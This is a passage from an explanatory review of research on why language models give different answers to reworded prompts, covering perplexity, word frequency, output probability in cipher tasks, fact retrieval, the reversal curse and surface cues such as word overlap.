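For each task, Gonen and colleagues wrote between 4 and 13 prompts, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and translated the results into other languages and back. This gave them roughly 100 to 180 prompts per task. In the classification tasks, they placed each prompt after 1,000 different inputs, added a list of the permitted answers, and averaged the perplexity of the whole text across the inputs. Accuracy varied widely between prompts. On AG News, a dataset of news articles, the largest OPT model was right 40.9% of the time with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

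The table shows the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for OPT and for Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size. A negative number means prompts with lower perplexity tended to have higher accuracy. The last two columns compare the three lowest-perplexity prompts with the handwritten ones.

| Task | Correlation, OPT | Correlation, Bloom | Gain from low perplexity, OPT (points) | Gain from low perplexity, Bloom (points) |
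|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 | +6.5 | −12.5 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 | +10.2 | +10.0 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 | −5.7 | +1.0 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | −0.04 | −0.25 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | +0.14 | −0.08 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −0.20 | −2.3 | +7.8 |

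On AG News, perplexity accounts for about 60% of the variance in OPT's accuracy across prompts. On IMDB, the relationship is weak, and for OPT it is reversed.

Even where the correlation is clear, low perplexity does not reliably identify the best prompt. Bloom's three lowest-perplexity prompts for AG News averaged 51.0% accuracy, hardly better than the average of all 108 prompts (50.3%) and much worse than the four handwritten ones (63.5%). On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate, where chance would give about one. Much of what makes a prompt work must therefore be specific to the model.

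Perplexity can also be low for reasons other than frequency. The prompts end with a list of permitted answers, and a question that asks for a "label" makes such a list easier to predict. Asking for a label is also a clearer request, which could improve accuracy by itself. In a separate task, translating single words, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better scores, where the score was the log probability of the correct word. An opening quotation mark at the end of a prompt makes almost any single word a more likely continuation, so this score can rise even if the correct word doesn't become more likely relative to other words. Across all prompts, the correlation between perplexity and score for OPT was between −0.44 and −0.48, depending on the language. It was mostly between −0.28 and −0.38 among prompts with quotation marks, and weaker than that among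 the others.

### Common words in mathematics problems

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, measured frequency without using the tested model. They looked up how common each word is in public collections of text and took the geometric mean over the sentence:

$$\mathrm{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

In a ten-word sentence, replacing one word with another that is a thousand times rarer cuts this number in half.

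The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, ten times in rarer words and ten times in more common ones. They kept the versions with the highest and lowest frequency. Three annotators trained in English linguistics compared both versions with the original, and the researchers kept only the 738 of 1,319 problems for which all three were sure that the meaning was the same.

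DeepSeek-V3 solved 63.55% of the problems when they were phrased in rare words and 71.54% when they were phrased in common words. Common wording also raised the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B by about 8 points. The gap did not close in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap was 5.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 7.6 at 72 billion. On commonsense questions, common wording raised scores by only about 2 points.

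These gains may not come from frequency. Lu and colleagues asked the rewriting model for "less common, more complex words" in one version and "more common, simpler words" in the other. The rare versions were about two school grades harder to read (6.4 against 4.4 on a standard formula). Complex substitutes can also distort a sentence. In one translation example, "child abuse or trauma" became "child exploitation or mental harm", which means something slightly different. The annotators may therefore have missed some changes of meaning.

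The pattern of flips also suggests that some problems had become harder. Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it also solved the common one. DeepSeek-V3 solved 59 problems only in the common version and none only in the rare version. Rewording normally causes flips in both directions, as in the French questions described earlier. The one-sided result is easier to explain if the rewriting damaged some of the rare versions.

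Lu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that rewriting a problem in common words improves accuracy over the original wording, because it compares the two rewritten versions only with each other. If DeepSeek-V3 had solved 75% of the same problems in their original wording, both rewrites would have lowered its accuracy, though the one in common words would have lowered it less.

One translation experiment was designed to separate the effect of frequency from that of complexity. Among 144 pairs of sentences with equally deep grammatical structure, translations of the more common wording still scored higher, at 20.8 against 16.0 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. However, the comparison doesn't control for the difficulty of the words. The reference is also a translation of the original sentence, so a faithful translation of an unusual synonym can lose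 points.

Another weakness of the basic formula is that it ignores word order. It would therefore rate the roundabout instructions in Zhan and colleagues' test as common, because only their construction is rare. A variant in the appendix of *Adam's Law* also counts pairs of neighboring words, which would partly account for word order.

The appendix also derives a link between word frequency and perplexity. If $\ell(x)$ is the logarithm of a sentence's perplexity, then

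$$\ell(x) = -\ln \mathrm{sfreq}(x) + \bar{\delta}_x + \bar{\eta}_x$$

Here $\bar{\delta}_x$ is the model's average error about how common the words are in general, and $\bar{\eta}_x$ is the average effect of context. The more common of two paraphrases is certain to have the lower perplexity only if the difference in $\ln \mathrm{sfreq}$ exceeds the largest possible errors for both sentences combined. In the ten-word example above, that difference is 0.69, which context can easily outweigh. If the preceding words raise one word's probability from 3% to 90%, that word's contribution falls by 3.4, or 0.34 when averaged over ten words. Context makes most words in a sentence more likely. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that lower perplexity does not prove that the answer will be better.

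### The probability of the answer

The studies above concern how familiar the question is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that the probability of the answer should matter more. Familiarity with an input helps mainly when the model can learn what it needs only from that particular input, as with a person's birthday. If a task follows a general rule, such as reversing a list of words, a model that has learned the rule can apply it to words it has rarely seen. The probability of the output, by contrast, matters whenever the model is unsure of the answer. Bayes' rule shows why:

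$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \cdot P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the input, and the second measures how probable that answer is as a piece of text. If only one answer fits, the second factor has no effect. But a model that has learned the task imperfectly gives several answers some chance of fitting, and the more common text then has an advantage.

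In one test, GPT-4 had to decode "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" from rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. It wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose the model's imperfect knowledge of the cipher made "owl" fit the coded letters nine times as well as "own", but "own" was a hundred times as probable at the end of such a sentence. The model would give "own" odds of 100 to 9, or a probability of about 92%. On a set of sentences in which a likely word had been swapped for an unlikely one, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the likely word more often than the correct one.

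For their main tests, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. The new words had the same number of letters and tokens as the ones they replaced, so a difference in token count can't explain the results. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When given sentences with the word order reversed, it restored 97% of the ordinary ones and 53% of the shuffled ones.

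The researchers then turned the tasks around, so that these sentences became the input. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the ordinary sentences into rot-13 and 11% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse them, their probability made no significant difference. Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison of the two effects. Moving 13 places forward in a 26-letter alphabet is the same as moving 13 places back, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 succeeded on 51% of ordinary sentences when the English was the output and on 21% when it was the input.

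These experiments varied the content of a sentence rather than the phrasing of a request, so the small effect of input probability doesn't rule out an effect of familiar wording. Output probability alone can't explain why a paraphrase changes a model's answer, since both versions of the question have the same correct answer. But it might determine the answer once unfamiliar wording has made the model uncertain. If so, most changes should be toward answers that are common in text. GPT-4's errors on less familiar ciphers are consistent with this. Its rot-13 outputs differed from the correct text by 3.4 character edits on average. With a shift of 10, which is much rarer online, the average was 68.4, and some outputs were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. McCoy and colleagues did not test whether rewording a question has the same effect.

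The words in an instruction can also affect the output. When GPT-4 was told to decode a cipher, it turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into a sentence about a "decryption" and a "programming language". An instruction without the words "decode" and "cipher" might have led to different mistakes.

Wording can also help by connecting a request to a common task. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both prompts included the formula, so the extra sentence didn't change the correct answer.

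### Reasoning models

GPT-4 answered these questions without writing out its reasoning at length. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Overall, o1-preview did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to generate more tokens before giving an improbable answer.

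The frequency of a task affected o1-preview less than it had earlier models. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though the second-letter version took far more tokens. Token counts can show a difference in difficulty even when accuracy is at its ceiling, which makes them useful for testing stronger models.

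These models are now old, and later cipher tests give only indirect evidence about their successors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) restates the argument with GPT-4's 51% and 13%. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on English and nonsense words. With a shift of three letters, GPT-4o decoded all of the English texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. When the prompt asked for a table of letter substitutions first, the valid tables it wrote were all correct. But averaged over encoding and decoding, it still got only 6% of the nonsense texts right, compared with 80% of the English ones. A bias toward probable text would explain this gap, but nonsense words also break into unusual tokens, which makes them harder to write correctly.

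GPT-4o's encoding results also suggest that familiarity with the input matters. The model correctly encoded 64% of the English texts and 4% of the nonsense ones, although the correct output looks meaningless in both cases. It failed on nearly everything with shifts of six and nine letters. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorized the coded forms of some English words under the shift of three, the most common of these ciphers online.

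Two other studies tested reasoning models or newer models. *CipherBank* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and other models, and found that all of them often made mistakes when decoding names in two of its ciphers. Names are harder to predict than ordinary words, but the study did not vary the probability of the answer separately. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 tried to decipher Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts written in an unknown cipher, and consistently guessed that the original language was English. This fits the same pattern, since English is the most common language in most training text, but guessing a language is a different task from choosing between likely and unlikely sentences. None of these tests shows how strongly the probability of an answer affects current reasoning models.

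### Familiarity compared with other factors

If familiarity is a major cause of brittleness, it should predict accuracy even when other properties of the prompt vary. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FAMICOM*, found that it does so only moderately. They drew questions from 28 multiple-choice tasks and put three worked examples from other tasks before each question. They compared a measure of familiarity, $f$, with a measure of complexity, $c$, based on the model's estimate of how many steps the question required, and combined the two as $f/c$.

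For Mistral-7B, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.43 for familiarity alone, 0.70 for low complexity alone and 0.85 for the combined score. Familiarity was measured as the average similarity between the stored vectors of the 20 least predictable tokens in the prompt, which had correlated better with accuracy than perplexity had. But the comparison was across different questions and tasks, which vary a lot in difficulty. Two paraphrases of the same question usually need the same number of steps, so complexity explains much less of the difference in accuracy between them.

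A second experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing wording. They had GPT-4 write four alternatives to the original description of each of five classification tasks, then chose among them. Choosing the prompt with the lowest perplexity, as Gonen and colleagues proposed, raised Mistral's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points over the original descriptions. The combined score raised it by 4.6. Most of the gain from perplexity came from AG News, where accuracy rose by 10.3 points. On offensive tweets, it fell by 1.9. So perplexity helps somewhat in choosing between wordings, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task, as it did for OPT and Bloom.

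Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, compared prompts with actual web text. They rewrote the instructions for 120 tasks in 26 ways, such as replacing words or changing the grammar, and tested five models. For each original instruction $O$ and paraphrase $P$, they searched FineWeb, a public collection of web pages with 350 billion tokens, for the closest passages, $T_O$ and $T_P$. They then computed

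$$\Delta = R(P, T_P) - R(O, T_O)$$

where $R$ is ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A positive value means that the paraphrase lies closer to its nearest passage than the original does. Most paraphrases that led to high task scores were no closer to web text than the originals, and Wahle and colleagues found no evidence that closeness explained the improvements.

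The test could easily have missed a real effect. FineWeb only stands in for the models' training data, which their developers had not released. Most prompts also had no close match, with ROUGE-L usually below 0.5, so the test often compared two distant passages. The single nearest passage also doesn't show how often a wording occurs. A phrase that appears once word for word would score higher than one that appears a million times in slightly different forms.

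Other results from the study are harder to reconcile with frequency as the main cause. Changes to word forms, such as a different modal verb, raised Command R+'s summarization scores by 23.6% but lowered those of two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, by about 16%. The models' training data surely differed, but a wording that is common on the web should be fairly common in all of it. Some of the successful paraphrases also added information. For example, "Determine how people feel about this text" did worse than a version that named the three permitted answers (positive, negative and neutral). The added information can explain that gain without any appeal to frequency, and the edit is not really superficial.

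All these studies compare wordings in models whose training was already complete. A direct test would train two models on the same facts and tasks, with a different wording common in each model's training text, and test both models on both wordings. If exposure is the cause, each model should do better on the wording that was more common in its training text. If one wording is clearer or easier, both models should do better on that wording.

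## Facts a model recalls under one wording and not another

A model can store a fact during training and still fail to retrieve it when a question is worded in an unfamiliar way, so rewording a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model has stored a fact if it can produce it in at least some context, and it retrieves the fact if it produces it in response to a particular prompt.

### One biography or several

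Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people so that they could control what a model was trained on. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and the employer determined a sixth fact, the city where the person worked. Each biography stated these facts in six sentences, each based on one of about 50 templates.

They pretrained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on everyone's biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model how to answer such questions, but the model had to learn the answers for the second half from the biographies.

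With one biography per person and the facts always in the same order, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and did best on birth dates, which always came first. More varied biographies raised the accuracy:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
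|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of facts | 41% |
| One wording, five orders of facts | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Repetition was no substitute for variety. A model more than five times as large still failed after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

This is causal evidence, unlike the correlations between perplexity and accuracy. The researchers chose which biographies each model received and kept the people, questions and training settings the same, so the difference in accuracy must come from the variety of the text. But the experiment tests whether a model can use a fact in a new form, not whether its answers change when a question is reworded. Going from a biography to a question is also a larger change than most paraphrases.

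### Why the name alone was not enough

The order of the facts mattered more than their wording, perhaps because a model predicts each word from the text before it. By the time a biography reaches the employer, it has given the person's name, birth date, birth city, university and major. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make about 13 million combinations, so fewer than 1% of the people share both with anyone else. The model can therefore predict the employer from the earlier facts without using the name, which is all that a question about the employer supplies.

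Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with probes. After training on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was correct only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text, hardly better than guessing. After training on five shuffled wordings of each biography, probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. Shuffling left the name as the only clue that always came first, so the model attached the facts to the name.

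Real training text describes some people many times and others once. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy for the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text instead did not have this effect. A model may therefore be able to recall a fact it has seen in only one wording, as long as it has seen similar facts in several.

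Including questions in pretraining also helped. When the model was trained on one biography of each person and questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

### Learning a form of request before learning the fact

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested smaller changes of form. For example, a model may complete "The capital of X is" correctly but fail after "The capital of X:". They trained two models in two stages. In the first stage, one model saw each fact in five forms and the other saw the same facts only as statements. In the second, both learned the same new facts, all as statements.

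The two models then retrieved the new facts almost equally well from statements, but differed sharply with the other forms. The second stage was the same for both, so the difference must come from the first. A model can therefore learn to respond to a form of request before it learns the facts it will later retrieve in response.

This ability seems to depend on the hidden state just before the answer. Two forms of request for the same fact produced more similar states in the model trained on five forms. By changing this state, Jang and colleagues could make a model retrieve a stored fact or prevent it from doing so. The effect carried over to other facts and relations, such as from capitals to currencies, so the change cannot simply have supplied one particular answer. This makes it stronger evidence than the patching by Liu and Chu, in which the copied state might have contained the answer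 itself. Altering the state only while a model was learning the new facts also changed which facts it could retrieve later.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used older models to show that varied wording has a limit. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each written in 30 paraphrases. The name always came first for some facts, and the description always came first for others. They then tested the model with new prompts in both orders.

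| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model could often recall a fact from a new wording that kept the order used in training, but when the order was reversed, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, nor did models trained on other facts in both orders.

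The reversal curse shows how closely retrieval can depend on the form in which a model learned a fact. It is not brittleness as defined here, because a reversed question has a different answer and so is not a paraphrase. The answer to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and the answer to "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" is Tom Cruise. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the curse results from next-token prediction. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B after A, but does not reward predicting A after B. The model can easily reverse the fact if it is in the prompt.

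GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parent's name instead, it could name the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs it had gotten right, even though at least one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

Training in both directions reduces the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on text with the word order reversed but names left intact. The models did far better on reversed questions. However, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several such training methods and found signs that, even after this training, models store the two directions as separate entries.

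### Stored and retrievable facts in larger models

Larger models store most well-documented facts but can't always retrieve them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

To test storage, the researchers gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model had either to continue the passage or to answer a question about it. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist, one in words close to the source and one in a more conversational style, and two asked for the band. The models answered each question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers among those that could be graded,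 the definitions for a fact $f$ are

$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

where $E_f$ contains the two storage tasks and $Q_f$ the four questions. The table divides the stored facts by how a model could retrieve them. All numbers are percentages of the tested facts.

| Model | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Stored but not known |
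|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 thus failed to retrieve 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having stored them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as stored but all four to count as known. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to store 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Real results aren't independent, so this example doesn't explain the whole gap, but it shows how much the stricter standard could contribute.

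Many of the failures also involve reversed questions. Among facts that GPT-5 had stored, it answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% and both reversed questions correctly for 74%. This gap is much smaller than GPT-4's gap on questions about celebrities and their parents, though the questions differ. GPT-5 missed one or both direct questions for 17.1% of the stored facts, so at most that share was recalled under one direct wording and not the other.

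Calderon and colleagues also compared the two phrasings directly and found no significant difference in success in 104 statistical tests across models, directions and question formats. They conclude that phrasing is not a factor, but their tests compare overall success rates, in which facts recalled only under one phrasing offset facts recalled only under the other. The result makes it unlikely that wording close to the source is generally easier for these models, but it doesn't rule out differences on individual facts.

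When the researchers offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. They take this as a sign that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But once "Love and Money" appears among the options, a model can also answer by starting from the band and retrieving its bassist, which is the direction of the original text. The result is therefore compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe.

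Facts from rarely visited pages were also harder to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Popular facts probably appear in more varied wordings, which would fit the biography experiments, but they also appear more often, and this comparison can't separate the effects of variety and frequency.

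### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's success on stored facts by 12 points for direct questions and 19 for reversed ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored, so reasoning seems mainly to help models retrieve facts rather than guess them. Models also failed to recall some facts with reasoning that they had recalled without it, and these rates don't subtract those losses.

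Some gains could come from chance, since a model that varies its answers more is more likely to get at least one right. But the models trained to reason also became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent, so reasoning might increase flips in such models.

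A reasoning model can write down related facts, which may supply the context that a short question lacks. But Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that invented facts in the reasoning make a wrong final answer more likely. By default, reasoning models also don't search their stored knowledge as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to search it better.

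### What follows for answer flips

If retrieval failures cause flips, the flips should occur mainly on facts that the training text states rarely or in only one form. Restating those facts in more ways, or training the model on more forms of request, should make its answers more stable. Reasoning should help too, at least in models trained for it. Putting the fact in the prompt should eliminate this kind of flip, so the explanation can't account for flips on questions that already contain their answer, such as the one about the color of corn.

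It is less clear what larger models alone would change. Calderon and colleagues argue that scale improves storage more than retrieval, since the share of facts that Gemma 3 stored but did not know grew from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But retrieval also improved with size in this family. The larger models stored far more facts, and the share of stored facts they knew without reasoning rose from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion.

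## Reliance on surface cues instead of meaning

A model may answer a question correctly only because of a surface cue, even when the question contains everything the model needs. An edit that removes the cue can then change the answer. The same explanation implies that a model will keep its answer when an edit changes the meaning but leaves the cue in place.

### Why training rewards surface cues

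A very simple classifier shows how training treats such cues. Suppose it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It adds up features of the input, $f_k$, each multiplied by a weight $w_k$, and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the sentence follows. The right answer $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual training objective, each example changes each weight by

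$$\Delta w_k = \eta \, (y - p) \, f_k$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Nothing in this formula separates features that reflect meaning from features that don't. A weight rises when its feature occurs in a pair where the second sentence follows and falls when it occurs in a pair where the second sentence doesn't, and the change is larger the further $p$ was from the right answer. Once a cue brings $p$ close to $y$ on most examples, the factor $(y - p)$ is small, and those examples exert little further pressure to learn anything else. Language models are far more complex, but their training also adjusts weights in proportion to the remaining error.

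*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined one such cue, word overlap, in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs used to train and test models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence whose words it contains. The rule fails for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

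In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it, so the rule alone was right 89% of the time where it applied. A model had little need to learn grammar even for the exceptions. In 133 of them, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get these right by learning that a missing negation means contradiction. If this second cue caused no errors elsewhere, the two together would be right about 95% of the time.

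McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs of sentences made from templates. The word-overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best language models for such tasks. All four scored well on MNLI's test questions. On HANS, they were nearly always right on the first half, but most accuracies on the second half were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information and didn't use it.

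Changing how a model is trained can improve its accuracy on this test. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the test and found that BERT, after ordinary training, was right on 9.5% of the word-overlap pairs where the rule fails. The best method for discouraging such cues without losing accuracy on the other pairs raised this to 55%. This is good evidence that training causes the reliance on the cue, though the improved model still got 45% of these pairs wrong.

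Newer models also use cues in this task. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models on 368 newly written items, which the models couldn't have memorized. Some items were in the style of MNLI, and others lacked its cues, such as negation words in the second sentence. All eight models showed the same pattern of reliance on cues as before.

The word-overlap rule illustrates both predictions of the cue explanation. If a model relies on it, changing "The actor paid the judge" to "The actor gave the judge money" could make a right answer wrong, because "gave" and "money" don't appear in the first sentence. Swapping the actor and the judge would leave the answer unchanged when it should change. The first prediction is brittleness, but tokenization, unfamiliar wording and close decisions would also produce it. The second is more specific to cues, so tests of it are more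 informative, even though they don't use superficial changes.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A cue can also be the grammatical pattern of a sentence, which is harder to see than word overlap. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The question is nonsense, but its parts of speech come in the same order as in "Where is Paris located?"

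To test whether training can produce this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately vague. For countries, one version was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". They then changed the wording and measured how often the model still supplied the right name:

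| Accuracy (%) of OLMo-2-Instruct | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording used in training | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Words with opposite meaning, same pattern | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Random words, same pattern | 24 | 22 | 13 |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Wording from another kind of fact | 42 | 51 | 40 |

Both predictions seem to hold. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by 40 points in the smallest model and 10 in the largest, while reversing the meaning had almost no effect. Replacing the wording with that used for another kind of fact, such as genre, roughly halved accuracy at every model size.

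But the experiment's design favors this outcome. Every statement says only that two things are associated, so the wording is almost the only clue to which kind of fact the model should supply. A model that has learned to give genres after one pattern and countries after another has learned its training task correctly. The experiment shows that models can learn to use such a cue, but not that they prefer it when they could also use the sentence's meaning. The result for opposites is also weaker than it looks, because a sentence denying an association has no right completion.

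Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% on the sentences with random words, even though they kept the grammatical pattern. The models must therefore have relied on the words as well as the pattern, and synonyms and even opposites are closer to the original words than random ones are.

Shaib and colleagues also tested for the effect in models they hadn't trained, including GPT-4o, using templates from the instruction-tuning collection FlanV2. Here they classed a template as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly under it, and as foreign if it answered wrongly. After they replaced words in both groups of templates with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with the familiar templates and 36% with the foreign ones in classifying the sentiment of tweets.

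Any effect of a template that persists when words are replaced with synonyms would produce such a gap. For example, if a model fails under one template because of its punctuation, it will probably fail again after a synonym replacement, which leaves the punctuation in place. The comparison therefore confirms that some templates suit some examples better than others, but not that grammar is the reason. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2, and they tested no reasoning models.

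### Answers that stay the same when the meaning changes

A more direct test of the second prediction is to change the meaning a lot while changing as few letters as possible. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues did this with 30 short moral scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and in the altered version "to shave him". They asked four language models and 374 people in the United States to rate how ethical each action was, from −4 to +4. Each person saw only one of the two versions.

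| Scenario | People, original | People, altered | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.9 | +0.5 | −3.9 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | +2.6 | −1.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.8 | +1.2 | −4.0 | −1.6 |

Over all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings shifted by 2.20 points between the original and altered versions. The models' average ratings shifted less, by 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments. The models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios (0.97 to 0.99) but much less on the altered ones (0.46 to 0.64).

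Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize by similarity of text rather than of meaning. The results for GPT-4o-mini fit that conclusion well, but the two larger Llama-based models responded to many of the changes. The correlations between their ratings of the original and altered versions (0.80 and 0.83) did not differ significantly from people's (0.54) after correction for multiple tests.

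The models might also have treated the unlikely word as a mistake and restored the likely one, much as GPT-4 wrote "own" where the correct decoding was "owl". The prompt stated that strange words were not errors, but a model may not have followed that. Restoring the expected word is useful when a prompt contains a typing error. A model that ignores small edits will therefore do well on a test of brittleness but badly on this one, so a low rate of answer flips alone doesn't show that a model has understood the question.

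A similar effect occurs with altered versions of famous puzzles, which share more text with the originals. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic logic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers, and found that models often gave the stock solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made well-known puzzles trivial, then moved them into new settings. Every model did better in the new settings on the 64 problems tested, so the models could solve the problems, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle must have interfered. Even models trained to reason gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. The cue in these studies is the memory of a particular text, so reliance on cues is hard to separate from memorization.

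### School mathematics with new names and numbers

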